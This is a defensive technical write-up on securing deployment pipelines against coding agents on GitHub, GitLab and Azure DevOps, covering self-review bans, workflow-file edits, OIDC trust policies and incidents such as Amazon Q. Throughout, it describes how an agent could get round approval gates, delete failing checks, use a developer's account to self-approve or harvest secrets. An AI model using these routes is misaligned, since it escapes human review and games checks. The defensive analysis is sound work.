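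The ban on self-review is more effective when the agent merges with the developer's account, because GitHub then requires a different account to approve the deployment. If the run starts under any other account, the agent can use the developer's account to approve it. The agent can do this through the API, using a token with enough permission, because GitHub (2021) added API support for approving deployments.

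### Schedules, re-runs and deploy keys

A scheduled run has no obvious initiator, so GitHub assigns one, called the actor. Someone who changes the repository's default branch becomes the actor for its scheduled workflows. GitHub also deactivates schedules in public repositories after 60 days without activity. Anyone with write access can reactivate a schedule by committing a new time for it, and that person or account then becomes the actor. An agent could become the actor this way while tidying up a workflow file.

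In organisations that don't use GitHub's centrally managed accounts, scheduled workflows keep running after their actor has left. If the self-review ban applies to that actor, it then prevents only a former colleague from approving the deployment. A nightly deployment also takes the latest commit on the default branch, so a single approval may cover everything that people and agents merged that day.

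An agent that finds a failed deployment may re-run it. Anyone with write access can re-run a workflow up to 50 times within 30 days of its first run, and each re-run uses the original commit. If production has no required reviewers, an agent could replace today's version of the shop with one from three weeks ago without merging anything. If reviewers are required, the re-run job should wait for their approval, because it still refers to the production environment.

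It is less clear who may then approve. GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022) explains that a re-run gets the privileges of whoever started the first run, and that GitHub separately records the person who re-ran it as the "triggering actor". The announcement of the self-review option refers to the user who "triggered" the run, which could mean either person. A team that relies on the ban should check who can approve by starting a run from one account in a test repository and re-running it from another.

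A deploy key is an SSH key that belongs to a repository instead of a user. When an agent pushes with one, GitHub labels the run with the administrator who verified the key when it was added, perhaps years earlier. GitHub documents this label but not how the self-review ban works in this case. If the ban follows the label, it blocks an administrator who may know nothing about the change and doesn't block the developer who requested it. Giving the agent its own account and no deploy key with write access removes the uncertainty.

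### GitLab and Azure DevOps

GitLab also has protected environments, on its Premium and Ultimate plans. Unlike GitHub, it blocks self-approval by default. According to GitLab's *Deployment approvals*, the user who triggers a pipeline can't approve its deployment job unless someone has enabled a setting that allows it.

The feature request that led to this box, GitLab's *Add approval settings "Prevent approval by MR merge triggerer" for Protect Environment*, shows that GitLab also checks who merged a change. Whoever merged it couldn't approve the resulting deployment, which, according to the request, was a nuisance for teams where only a trusted engineering lead merges. Under the proposed design, ticking the box makes GitLab approve the deployment automatically whenever the triggerer is an eligible approver. That may suit a trusted lead, but if an agent's account can merge and is an eligible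 approver, the agent's merge also approves the deployment.

GitLab can require more approvals than GitHub. An environment can have several approval rules, each for a different group. In an example from an older edition of GitLab's documentation, operators can't run a production job until two members of the security group and one tester have approved it. A user can give only one approval per deployment, even if they belong to both groups, so the job needs approvals from three accounts. If a bot merged the voucher fix under such rules, the developer who asked for the fix could give at most one of the three approvals. GitLab has an open proposal to let one user approve on behalf of several groups, which would make it possible to approve a job with fewer accounts.

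On GitLab, someone on the environment's "Allowed to deploy" list still has to start a deployment job after it is approved. GitLab's *Protected environments* explains how to add people who can't push or merge code to that list.

GitLab's weak point is that anyone with the Maintainer role can edit the approval rules or remove the protection, so an agent with that role could remove the gate. A GitLab administrator can also approve any deployment. For large organisations, GitLab recommends putting the protection on a group of projects, under the control of operators. Developers can then be Maintainers of a single project without being able to override the group's rules. Even then, if a rule's only approver has their account deleted, GitLab reassigns the rule so that any Maintainer can approve, and records the change as an audit event.

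Azure DevOps attaches its checks to a wider range of resources. Microsoft's *Define approvals and checks* describes approvals on environments, variable groups, and service connections, which hold the logins to outside systems such as a cloud provider. A pipeline stage can't start until it has passed every check on every resource it uses. The checks are outside the pipeline file, so editing that file doesn't change them. If an agent edited the web shop's pipeline to leave out the production environment, the job would still need the service connection and have to wait for that connection's approver. GitHub gives similar protection only if the administrator has kept the credentials inside the environment.

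The person who sets up an Azure approval chooses whether approvers may approve their own runs. When a group is listed as an approver, approval from one member is enough, though *Configuring Manual Approval Steps in Azure DevOps*, a guide by the software vendor Data Migrators, mentions an option to set a minimum number of approvers. Azure fixes the list of approvers when a run's checks begin, so removing a compromised account from the list doesn't stop it from approving a run that is already waiting. An administrator would have to cancel the run or disable the account.

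Azure's branch check has a flaw similar to that of GitHub's "Protected branches only" setting. It can require protected branches, but it treats a branch as protected if any policy applies to it, even one unrelated to review, such as a repository-wide scan of pushes for leaked secrets. Administrators of a resource can bypass its approvals, as on GitHub, and Azure shows who did so. Microsoft doesn't list branch control among the checks that administrators can bypass.

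All three systems decide who may approve a deployment by comparing accounts. Their deployment rules don't check who asked an agent for the change, so when a bot merges it, the developer who requested it can still approve the deployment. GitLab's multiple approvals make up for this best, because they involve other people regardless of who requested the change.

### A configuration for the web shop

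On GitHub, with a public repository or an Enterprise plan, the web shop could set up production as follows:

- The required reviewers are a small team of people with read access to the repository. They don't assign work to agents there, so whoever approves a deployment hasn't asked for the change.
- Self-review prevention is on, and administrator bypass is off.
- Only main can deploy, by name. Main has its own protection, which applies to administrators too and requires a person's review.
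- The deployment secrets are in the production environment and nowhere else.
- The agent has its own account, with no administrator rights and no place on the reviewing team. People do the merging.

Anyone with read access can retrieve an environment's rules through the API, so a short daily script can warn the team if a rule changes.

The choice of reviewers matters most. If none of them directs agents, the gaps in how GitHub defines the initiator matter much less, because any approver is independent of the request. A company with four developers who all use agents can't arrange this. Its best substitute is to have the developers who request changes merge them themselves, so that GitHub counts the requester as the initiator and requires someone else to approve. This depends partly on habit, because an agent with write access can still re-run a deployment under its own name. A custom rule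 could compare the approver with a record of who gave the agent its task, but the company would have to write the app that applies the rule.

Even the full configuration doesn't detect an agent using a reviewer's account or isolate the machine that runs the job. GitHub warns that jobs on self-hosted runners don't run in isolated containers, even when they use environments, so the shop should keep its production jobs on runners that no other workflow can use. The job the reviewer approves also takes its commands from the workflow file in the repository. If the agent's pull request changed that file as well as the voucher code, the job will run the agent's commands with production secrets.

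## When the change alters the pipeline itself

Premise 3 is that the agent cannot change the gate by changing files. For the web shop, this is true of the parts of the gate in the platform's settings but not of the parts in the workflow file.

### Which version of the workflow runs

GitHub normally runs a workflow from the file in the commit that triggered it. Suppose the agent, while fixing the voucher bug, also edits the workflow file on its own branch. When it pushes the branch, any workflow that responds to the push runs from the agent's version. When it opens a pull request, GitHub runs the tests on a trial merge of the branch into main, which also contains the agent's version. Nobody has to approve the file first, except with agents like Copilot cloud agent, whose workflows by default don't run until someone clicks to allow them.

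An agent that edits the pipeline file can add jobs, remove checks and reference more of the repository's secrets. It can also change which events start a job, so a deployment that normally runs after a merge could run from the agent's branch instead. If a gate is defined only in this file, a contributor can bypass it by editing the file.

Security researchers call the abuse of this arrangement "poisoned pipeline execution". OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists it among the ten main security risks in CI/CD. Palo Alto Networks' *Direct Poisoned Pipeline Execution* defines it as an attack in which someone who can reach the source code, but not the machines that build it, gets those machines to run commands by putting the commands in the pipeline's configuration.

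MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes three forms of the attack. In the direct form, the attacker edits the pipeline definition. In the indirect form, the attacker edits something the definition calls, such as a build script or a unit test. In the public form, an attacker without write access sends a pull request from a fork.

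An agent with write access has the access that the definition describes, though it needn't be an attacker. If told to make a failing pipeline pass, it might delete the failing check. Attackers have used stolen accounts to get the same access. MITRE lists Shai-Hulud, malicious software that used such accounts to add its own workflow to repositories.

MITRE advises against running unreviewed code in a pipeline and, where that is unavoidable, recommends isolated machines without secrets. It also advises giving write access to as few people as possible. An organisation could follow both pieces of advice by having its agent work from a fork. According to GitHub (2026), workflows that run on contributions from forks under the ordinary "pull_request" event get neither the repository's secrets nor write permission. If the agent has to push to the shared repository, the organisation depends on protections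 outside the workflow file.

### What an edited file can and can't change

The table shows how well the web shop's protections work against an edited workflow file, first on the agent's branch and then after someone merges it. A trust policy is the cloud provider's rule about which jobs may take on a role.

| Protection | Edited file on the agent's branch | Edited file merged into main |
|---|---|---|
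| Production accepts deployments only from main | GitHub refuses the job | No help, since the file is now on main |
| Production has required reviewers | A job that names production can't start without approval | The job waits, then runs the edited commands |
| Secrets in the production environment | Out of the job's reach | Available to the edited job after approval |
| Trust policy that accepts only production jobs | The provider refuses the job | The provider accepts the edited job after approval |
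| Trust policy that accepts any job from the repository | No help | No help |
| Repository-wide secrets | The job can read them | The job can read them |
| A check written as a workflow step | The edit can remove it | The edit can remove it |

Before the merge, the platform's protections are enough as long as the shop has left no production credential outside the environment. After the merge, the protections still make the deployment job wait for approval, but the reviewer may think they are approving a voucher fix when the job itself has changed. Whoever reviews the pull request therefore has to notice the edit to the workflow file.

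Checks written as workflow steps are the easiest to remove or bypass. Suppose the shop's workflow looks up a change ticket and stops if nobody has approved it. An edit could delete that step or let the job continue after the step fails. The shop could instead make the ticket check a custom rule on the production environment, which GitHub applies to every job that references that environment.

Required tests offer less protection if the agent can edit the workflow file that runs them. The rules for the main branch can require a passing check called "tests" and accept the result only from GitHub Actions. But if the agent emptied the job that produces the result, GitHub Actions would still report a pass under the right name. Job token permissions have a similar weakness. A read-only default applies only to workflows that don't set their own permissions, and an edited workflow can give its token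 more.

GitHub rejects a push that edits a workflow file if the token lacks a separate permission for changing those files. An agent that only fixes application code doesn't need this permission. The restriction doesn't apply to pushes made with an SSH key, so the agent shouldn't have one either. It also doesn't cover the scripts and tests that a workflow calls, so an agent can still alter the pipeline indirectly by editing them.

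### What GitHub changed in 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and July 2026, GitHub made several changes to how workflows start and what they can access. In a July summary, GitHub presents most of them as a response to attacks that compromise one project and use its credentials to spread to others. Many of the changes restrict people without write access, so they do less to contain an agent that has it.

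GitHub's "pull_request_target" event starts a workflow in response to a pull request and gives it the repository's secrets, even when the pull request comes from a fork. Some projects need this, for example to produce test reports that depend on a private package store. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* explains that GitHub used to take the workflow file from the branch the pull request asked to merge into. Attackers exploited flaws that maintainers had fixed on main but that remained in old branches. In December 2025, GitHub began always taking the file from the default branch, which in the web shop is main. The agent therefore can't supply the file for such a workflow by pushing a new branch and opening a pull request to merge into it.

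The same update changed how environments apply their branch restrictions to pull requests. GitHub used to check the name of the pull request's source branch, which the contributor chooses. It now checks the name of the ref the job runs on. For an ordinary pull request, this is the trial merge, whose name begins with "refs/pull/". An environment that accepts only main therefore blocks the job, whatever the agent named its branch.

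A "pull_request_target" job passes a main-only restriction because it runs on main. The agent can't change the workflow file without a merge. But if the workflow fetches and runs the pull request's code, the agent's code runs inside the production environment once a reviewer approves the job. The web shop should not name its production environment in any such workflow.

The December change also broke some legitimate set-ups for deploying from pull requests, because their branch patterns no longer matched. GitHub suggests adding a pattern for pull requests or, as a last resort, turning the branch rules off, and acknowledges the risk to secrets. If the web shop added that pattern to production, a pull request's own workflow file could be used to request production secrets. A preview of the redesigned checkout page belongs in a separate environment with its own, less powerful secrets.

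In June 2026, GitHub changed "checkout", the component that workflows use to fetch code. According to GitHub, version 7 blocks "pull_request_target" workflows, and some workflows that a pull request triggers indirectly, from fetching a fork's pull request unless maintainers opt out. GitHub also extended the block to older supported versions, and it was in effect by 30 July, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). Workflows that name an exact version need a manual update. The change does not affect pull requests from branches in the same repository, so it does not limit an agent that can push there.

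Another June change restricts writing to the cache, where jobs save files such as downloaded libraries for later runs to reuse. Previously, a workflow that a stranger started by commenting on an issue could write to the main branch's cache. A trusted workflow might later load those files, including any malicious code. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, a workflow can now only read that cache if people without write access can trigger it.

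This change helps with agents. Some organisations run an agent in their pipeline whenever someone comments on an issue, and before the change, instructions planted in a comment could have led the agent to save harmful content to the cache, where the deployment job would load it. But workflows started by a push, a schedule or a manual request can still write to the cache. An agent that can manually start a workflow on main can therefore still cause that workflow to do so, although the agent can't change the workflow's commands without a merge.

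### Rules about who and what may start a workflow

By default, everyone with write access to a repository can start workflows. Workflow execution protections, which GitHub introduced in June 2026, let administrators restrict this for a repository, an organisation or a whole enterprise. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes two kinds of rule. Actor rules list who may start a workflow, and can name users, roles, apps or Copilot. Event rules list which events may start one. Administrators can first run the rules in a trial mode that reports what they would have blocked.

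TechRepublic still described the feature as a preview at the end of July. GitHub has since announced its general availability, roughly in line with the six-month timeline in the March roadmap.

GitHub warns in its announcement that an attacker could modify the workflow file in a commit to run malicious code, and claims that the protections "close that gap". They close it only for the accounts and events they block. Neither kind of rule examines the file, so if the rules allow the agent's account, its edited workflow still runs. If they block the account, the agent's pushes don't start any workflows, so its tests don't run until someone else starts them. After a merge, GitHub treats the account that merged as having started the run, so a rule against the agent no longer matters. If a local agent uses the developer's credentials, GitHub applies the developer's permissions.

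A middle course seems best for the web shop. It could forbid "pull_request_target" and let only maintainers start workflows manually, which GitHub also gives as an example. The agent's pushes and pull requests would still trigger the tests, which is safe as long as those jobs can't access a valuable secret. The March roadmap also includes a plan to withhold some secrets from modified workflows.

On 28 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would hold some workflow runs it considers potentially malicious. A held run can't start until a collaborator with write access approves it through a logged-in web session, so a local agent with only the developer's token couldn't approve one. GitHub applies the hold automatically, but only to public repositories on github.com, so it doesn't protect a web shop whose repository is private. TechRepublic notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed what it looks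 for or how often it expects to be wrong. GitHub also doesn't specify whether the account that started the run may approve it. The hold may catch someone using a stolen account to add credential-stealing code to a repository, but an administrator can't count on it to detect that an agent has removed a ticket check.

### How often agents change pipelines

The amount of extra review that pipeline files need depends partly on how often agents change them. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 33,580 pull requests from five agents: Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. About 7% of the pull requests (2,383) changed a pipeline definition. The 3.25% in the paper's abstract is the share of all changed files that were in YAML, a common configuration format, and only a third of those belonged to pipelines.

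The pull requests that changed pipelines were merged slightly less often than the rest (67.8% against 71.8%), but this varied widely by agent. Copilot's were merged more often when they changed the pipeline (58.7% against 40.9%), while Codex's were merged less often (77.0% against 82.9%). Workflow runs succeeded about equally often whether the pull request had changed the pipeline (75.6%) or not (74.9%). Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code and suggests that most of these changes may not need extra scrutiny.

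That conclusion may be right about broken builds, but success rates are a poor measure of whether a gate still works, because a workflow that has lost its strictest check will succeed more often. Ghaleb didn't measure how many of the 1,615 merged pull requests weakened a control. The sample also consists of popular open-source projects, and a company's private deployment pipeline may differ from theirs. The 7% figure is more useful, because it suggests that a rule covering only pipeline files would not affect most of an agent's work.

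In Barnes and colleagues' terms, the voucher fix is data-plane work, and removing the ticket check is a control-plane change because it alters a gate. They note that a single malicious control-plane change can affect every later release, which is a reason to review pipeline files more strictly than other code.

Barnes and colleagues also worry about gradual escalation. An organisation might let an agent write patches, then edit workflows, then adjust deployment thresholds. Each step could seem reasonable, yet together they would move control over releases from people to the agent. Barnes and colleagues raise this as an open question and don't report a case of it.

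### Putting pipeline files under someone else's control

The easiest remedy is to require a particular person's approval for changes to pipeline files. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS assigns parts of the repository to people or teams, and a branch rule can require an owner's approval whenever a pull request changes files in their part. The web shop would assign the workflow directory, the deployment scripts and CODEOWNERS itself to the people who run production.

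The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner because the agent can edit it too. GitHub uses the version on the branch the pull request would merge into, so the agent can't remove an owner and escape their review in the same pull request. But if the file has no owner, one harmless-looking pull request could remove the rule and a later one could change the workflow. Code owners also have no effect before a merge, so the agent's edited workflow can still run on its own branch. The secrets therefore have to be out of that workflow's reach as well.

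Organisations can also keep the deployment job in a separate repository that the agent can't write to. GitHub lets one workflow call another, so the shop's own file would need only a line that calls the shared deployment workflow. The agent could still delete that line or add a different job beside it, so this protects production only if the credentials go to the shared workflow and not to any job in the shop's repository.

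GitLab's central control is stronger because a project can't opt out of it. GitLab's *Pipeline execution policies* describes how an organisation on the Ultimate plan can keep a pipeline definition in one project and enforce it in many others. A policy can add jobs to a project's pipeline, and the project's own file can't override them. By default, GitLab also ignores requests to skip the pipeline. The policy's opening checks run before everything else, and if they fail, no later job runs. Before GitLab 18.10, some jobs could run despite a failed check, so a self-managed installation on an older version lacks this guarantee.

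Adding enforced jobs doesn't remove the jobs the agent has written. If the web shop were on GitLab and wanted full control, it could use the strategy that replaces the project's whole pipeline. It should then avoid including the project's own pipeline file in the policy, because that would let the project customise the enforced jobs. Even a completely replaced pipeline may run build scripts from the agent's branch, so the indirect form remains possible.

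One of GitLab's sample checks fails any merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) that changes the pipeline file or the Makefile, a build script. GitLab advises running critical checks in every pipeline rather than only when it detects changes to certain files, because rewriting a branch's history can hide those changes.

### The cost to legitimate pipeline work

Developers have good reasons to change pipelines, such as adding tests, speeding up builds and replacing outdated components. They may resent waiting for a central team to approve a one-line edit, and an urgent repair could wait for days if the owner is on holiday.

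Central enforcement can also break pipelines. In GitLab, if a policy puts testing before deployment and a project lists those stages in the opposite order, the pipeline fails. Pipelines don't start for users who lack read access to the policy's file, and if someone deletes or renames that file, pipelines in every project that depends on it may stop working. These are serious problems for an organisation with hundreds of projects, where one careless edit to the policy could do more damage than one to any single workflow.

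GitLab's enforced policies blocked some teams that had been skipping pipelines for legitimate reasons. GitLab agreed that some of these cases were valid and let administrators exempt chosen users and bots.

The objection is a good argument against sending every pipeline edit to a central team, but not against protecting the few files that deploy to production. If agents in private companies behave like those in Ghaleb's sample, even a rule for all pipeline files would affect about one in 14 of their pull requests. The web shop can reduce this further by keeping tests and deployment in separate workflow files. Developers and agents could then change the test workflow after ordinary review, as long as its jobs can't access production credentials. Only changes to the deployment workflow and the scripts it calls would need approval from an owner on the production team. At least two people should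 be able to give that approval, so an absence doesn't block an urgent fix.

Exemptions need the same care. A bot that updates documentation may not need to run the full pipeline, so exempting it carries little risk. But if the coding agent uses the same account, it can also skip the enforced checks on the voucher fix. Giving each bot its own account avoids this.

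## Production credentials tied to one approved job

An edited workflow file is dangerous mainly because of the credentials its jobs can obtain. Premise 4 is that production credentials go only to the job a reviewer approved. If that holds, the agent can write any workflow on its branch and still have no credentials to deploy to production with. Whether it holds depends on where the organisation keeps the credentials and which jobs can get them.

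### Three places to keep a deployment credential

If the web shop stored its cloud key as a repository secret, the agent could get the key by running a workflow on its own branch, without a merge or an approval.

Attackers who gain write access already use workflows to steal credentials. Keycard's *The Missing Authorization Layer in GitHub Actions* describes Megalodon, a May 2026 campaign that pushed more than 5,700 malicious commits to over 5,500 repositories in under six hours. The commits added workflows that collected AWS keys, SSH keys and dozens of other kinds of secret. Keycard is a security vendor, so its figures deserve some caution, but GitHub described the same method when it announced its own protections.

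An environment secret is much safer, because a job on the agent's branch can't read it. But the key is the same in every deployment, so if a command in an approved job copies it, the copy works from any machine until someone replaces the key. GitHub masks secrets in logs, but this gives little protection. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, recalls a 2021 warning from GitHub's security researchers that code in a workflow can still read a secret and print it in another form. The engineer who pasted the key into GitHub may also have left it in a file on a laptop, where a local agent could find it, as one did at PocketOS.

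The third option is to store no key. The job proves its identity, called a workload identity, to the cloud provider, which then gives it temporary credentials. GitHub supports this through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another. GitHub introduced this for cloud deployments in 2021, according to Houwing, and now recommends it over long-lived credentials stored as secrets. It works only if the other service accepts OIDC tokens, so the web shop still needs an environment secret for a supplier that issues only fixed keys.

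### How a job gets temporary credentials

Before the first deployment, an administrator registers GitHub with the cloud provider as a trusted issuer of tokens and attaches a trust policy to the deployment role. Each deployment then goes as follows:

1. The deployment job passes the environment's rules and starts. Its workflow file gives it a permission called "id-token: write", which lets it request an identity token but doesn't let it change anything.
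2. The job requests a token from GitHub. It can specify the audience, meaning the service that should accept the token.
3. GitHub fills in the token's claims, which are statements about the job such as its repository, branch and environment, and signs the token. The job can't alter them without invalidating the signature.
4. The job sends the token to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and the expiry time and compares the claims with the trust policy.
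5. If everything matches, the provider returns short-lived credentials for the role, and the job uses them to deploy the shop.

An abridged token for the web shop's deployment job would look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "repo:webshop/shop:environment:production",
  "aud": "webshop-deploy",
  "repository": "webshop/shop",
  "ref": "refs/heads/main",
  "environment": "production",
  "event_name": "push",
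  "workflow_ref": "webshop/shop/.github/workflows/deploy.yml@refs/heads/main",
  "runner_environment": "github-hosted",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790000300
}
```

The last two claims give the issue and expiry times in seconds. They are five minutes apart here, as in an example token from an older edition of GitHub's documentation. The cloud credentials have a separate lifetime that depends on the provider's settings.

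Trust policies usually check the subject claim, "sub". According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the default subject ends with the environment's name if the job refers to an environment. Otherwise, it ends with "pull_request" if a pull request started the workflow, and with the branch or tag if not. None of the claims records whether anyone approved the job.

### Two trust policies for the web shop

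The web shop could write its trust policy loosely or strictly. In the notation that Google Cloud uses, where "assertion" means the token, a loose policy accepts any job in the repository:

```
assertion.repository == 'webshop/shop'
```

A strict policy accepts only jobs that refer to the production environment:

```
assertion.sub == 'repo:webshop/shop:environment:production'
```

Under the loose policy, the agent can add a job to a workflow on its own branch, give the job permission to request a token, and receive production credentials. The token correctly identifies the agent's branch, but the policy doesn't check the branch. The shop's main advantage over using a repository secret is that the credentials expire.

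Under the strict policy, the provider refuses to give that job credentials because its token's subject ends with a branch name or "pull_request". If the agent adds the line "environment: production", GitHub blocks the job before it can get credentials, because production accepts deployments only from main.

The strict policy depends on the environment's rules. If the production environment has none, any job that names it starts immediately with the subject the policy requires, and the provider can't distinguish it from an approved job. On a plan without required reviewers, the subject can show at most that the job ran from main.

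The policy also has to name the environment exactly. If an administrator accepts any subject that contains an environment, so as to cover both staging and production, the agent's job could name a new environment. GitHub would create that environment without rules, and the provider would accept the job's token.

A policy that accepts only the main branch is a less obvious mistake. GitHub leaves the branch out of the subject when a job refers to an environment. A policy that requires the subject to end in main will therefore reject the approved deployment job and accept jobs on main that bypass the environment. The table compares the four policies, assuming that the production environment accepts only main and has required reviewers.

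| Job | Any job in the repository | Subject ends in main | Any environment | Production environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the agent's branch, with no environment | Gets credentials | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| On the agent's branch, naming a new environment | Gets credentials | Refused | Gets credentials | Refused |
| On the agent's branch, naming production | GitHub blocks it | GitHub blocks it | GitHub blocks it | GitHub blocks it |
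| On main after a merge, with no environment | Gets credentials | Gets credentials | Refused | Refused |
| On main after a merge, naming production | Gets credentials after approval | Refused | Gets credentials after approval | Gets credentials after approval |

Small errors can also make a strict policy block legitimate deployments. For example, GitHub replaces a colon in an environment's name with "%3A", so a policy written with the colon never matches. Copying the subject from the output of GitHub's debugging tool, which prints the claims a job would send, is a better fix than the wildcard an engineer in a hurry might use.

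A policy that checks only the token's audience could accept a job from someone else's repository. The audience is by default the address of the repository's owner, and GitHub suggests using it to limit access to one organisation, but a job can request a different one.

### Requiring a particular workflow

The strict policy accepts any approved job that names production, whichever workflow file it comes from. The web shop can narrow the policy with claims that identify the workflow, several of which GitHub added in January 2023. The "workflow_ref" claim gives the file's path and branch. A policy that requires the shop's deployment file on main would refuse a job from a new workflow file, even if a careless reviewer had approved the job. It would still accept an approved job from an edited deployment file, because the path stays the same after the edit is merged.

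The "job_workflow_ref" claim, which identifies the reusable workflow that a job calls, is more useful against such edits. If the web shop keeps its deployment workflow in a repository that the agent can't write to, the trust policy can require that workflow by name. The provider will then refuse credentials to any job that the agent adds alongside the one that calls it.

Some organisations want this condition in the subject, and GitHub lets administrators choose which claims the subject contains. With the repository, the environment and the reusable workflow included, the shop's subject becomes:

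```
repo:webshop/shop:environment:production:job_workflow_ref:webshop/deploy/.github/workflows/deploy.yml@refs/heads/main
```

A custom subject replaces the default one. If the administrator includes only the reusable workflow, the subject omits the environment, and a policy that checks only the subject no longer requires a job to have passed the gate. Repository administrators can also opt out of their organisation's template, which is another reason not to give an agent the administrator role.

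The shared workflow should deploy a finished container image, without running scripts from the shop's repository. If it runs those scripts, the agent's code runs inside the one job that the provider trusts.

Organisations with many repositories can also use custom properties, which are labels that an administrator attaches to a repository, such as its business unit or the sensitivity of its data. GitHub can include these labels as claims, a feature that became generally available on 2 April 2026, according to *GitHub Actions Early April 2026 Updates*. One trust policy can then cover every repository labelled "payments", without a list of repository names to maintain.

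These claims describe the repository, so a job on the agent's branch has the same ones as the approved deployment. A policy that checks only these claims would accept any job from the repository. When a property has several values, GitHub joins them into one string and suggests searching it for the wanted value. A policy that searches for "prod" would also accept "nonprod".

### The new subject format

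In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a change to the default subject. The old format identifies a repository only by its name and its owner's name. If the web shop closed its GitHub organisation and someone else registered the name, the new owner could create a repository called "shop" and obtain tokens with the same subject. A cloud role that still trusted the old shop would trust the new one. GitHub's new format adds permanent ID numbers, which it never reassigns:

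```
repo:webshop@123456/shop@456789:environment:production
```

GitHub originally put a hyphen between the name and the number, but names can contain hyphens, so two different repositories could in principle produce the same string. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes this flaw and confirms that GitHub fixed it by switching to "@", which can't appear in a user or repository name.

Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 use the new format. Others keep the old format unless an administrator opts in. The UK Ministry of Justice's *OIDC immutable subjects*, guidance for its own infrastructure teams, warns that switching a repository requires matching changes to its trust policies, and recommends reviewing deployments before enabling the format widely. If the web shop renamed its repository today, its exact policy would refuse deployments until someone updated it.

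The new format protects against strangers who take over an abandoned name, but it doesn't restrict an agent that can push to the real repository, because the agent's jobs carry the same ID numbers as everyone else's.

### What GitHub has shipped of its plans for secrets

GitHub's March 2026 roadmap included two changes that would strengthen premise 4 for organisations that still store keys. One, scoped secrets, would let an administrator tie a secret to a branch, an environment, a workflow's path or a trusted reusable workflow. A modified or unexpected workflow wouldn't receive the secret, and reusable workflows would get their own secrets directly, without relying on the calling workflow to pass them. GitHub planned a preview within three to six months and general availability at about six months, around September.

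The other change would make secret management a separate permission from write access, also within three to six months. Currently, an agent with the Write role can replace a repository secret even though it can't view the old value in the settings. If the approved deployment job reads that secret, it uses the agent's value. The web shop can avoid this by storing all the job's secrets in the production environment.

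GitHub has released other parts of the roadmap, including the workflow execution protections and, on 28 October, lockfiles (GitHub, 2026), which fix the exact version of each outside component that a workflow uses. This matters for credentials because those components run inside the job and can read any credentials it can. But neither scoped secrets nor the new permission appears in GitHub's July list of completed changes, and it is unclear whether GitHub has released either since. Until an administrator sees the new permission in the organisation's settings, it is safest to assume that write access still allows changing secrets.

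Custom roles don't solve the problem in the meantime. Since June 2025, organisations have been able to create roles that can manage secrets or environments, according to GitHub (2025). A release engineer can then have those powers without being an administrator. An agent's account shouldn't have such a role, because it covers the production environment's secrets.

GitLab already offers something close to scoped secrets in its Secrets Manager, which became generally available in October as a paid addition to the Premium and Ultimate plans (GitLab, 2026). A job gets a secret only if its pipeline file declares it and the job falls within the secret's scope. One rule can require both a protected branch and a production environment. GitLab advises security teams to assume that the agents in a job will use any credential the job can access. A malicious component in a job can still read the secrets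 that the job declared, but not the project's other secrets.

### The Amazon Q extension

Teams tend to restrict the credentials of deployment jobs but forget those of build and test jobs, which run unreviewed code more often. In July 2025 this oversight led to a malicious release of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the project's configuration for CodeBuild, AWS's build service, contained a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. An attacker used the token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the project's automation released that code in version 1.84.0. None of the project's controls stopped the code, but AWS found that it failed to run because of a syntax error. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and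 released version 1.85.0.

In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) explains how the token could leak. CodeBuild needs the token to read the repository and set up automatic builds. An outsider could submit a pull request containing code that extracted the token from the build environment's memory during the build. If the token also had write permission, the outsider could then commit to the repository. AWS has made this kind of extraction harder, but warns that code in a build can still access anything the build environment can. It recommends removing write permissions unless they are absolutely necessary.

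Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told The Stack that no outsiders had seen the commit that extracted the token and that, according to his research, the problem went beyond the two repositories AWS had named.

The Amazon Q attacker was a person without write access, but the same arrangement would let an agent bypass review. If the web shop's test job held a token that could push to main despite the branch's protection, the agent could write test code that merged its own change before anyone reviewed either. Workload identity with the cloud provider wouldn't prevent this, because the token gives access to GitHub. In the Amazon Q case, giving the build read-only access would have stopped the attacker from committing anything, and a required reviewer would at least have made a person look at the release.

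Older organisations may have this weakness by default. Houwing notes that GitHub made the default job token read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. In 2022, GitHub also added a setting that stops workflows from approving pull requests, but left approval allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. Where approval is still allowed, a workflow that the agent edited might approve the agent's pull request and satisfy the approval rule on main. An administrator should disallow approval by workflows.

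AWS had another problem with CodeBuild's configuration in January 2026. *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) reports that researchers found a flaw in the filters on four AWS repositories. The filters were supposed to start builds only for trusted accounts, but they matched account numbers too loosely, which is the same kind of error as a wildcard in a trust policy. An outsider who obtained a suitable number could have gained administrative permissions.

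### Shared machines

Unlike GitHub's own runners, a self-hosted runner may run many jobs one after another. If the web shop uses one such machine for everything, the agent's test code could leave a program running there that reads the production job's credentials when that job runs the next day. This could happen even if the trust policy and the reviewer's check both worked as intended. The credentials' short lifetime wouldn't help either, because the program would read them while they were still valid. GitHub therefore advises treating environment secrets on self-hosted runners as carefully as any other secrets.

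A self-hosted machine in the cloud may also have its own role, which any job on the machine can use without an OIDC token. If that role can change production, those jobs can bypass the trust policy on the deployment role.

The simplest fix is to run deployments on GitHub-hosted machines and use the "runner_environment" claim in the trust policy to require this. The claim only distinguishes GitHub-hosted machines from self-hosted ones, so an organisation that must deploy from its own network still has to keep separate machines for production.

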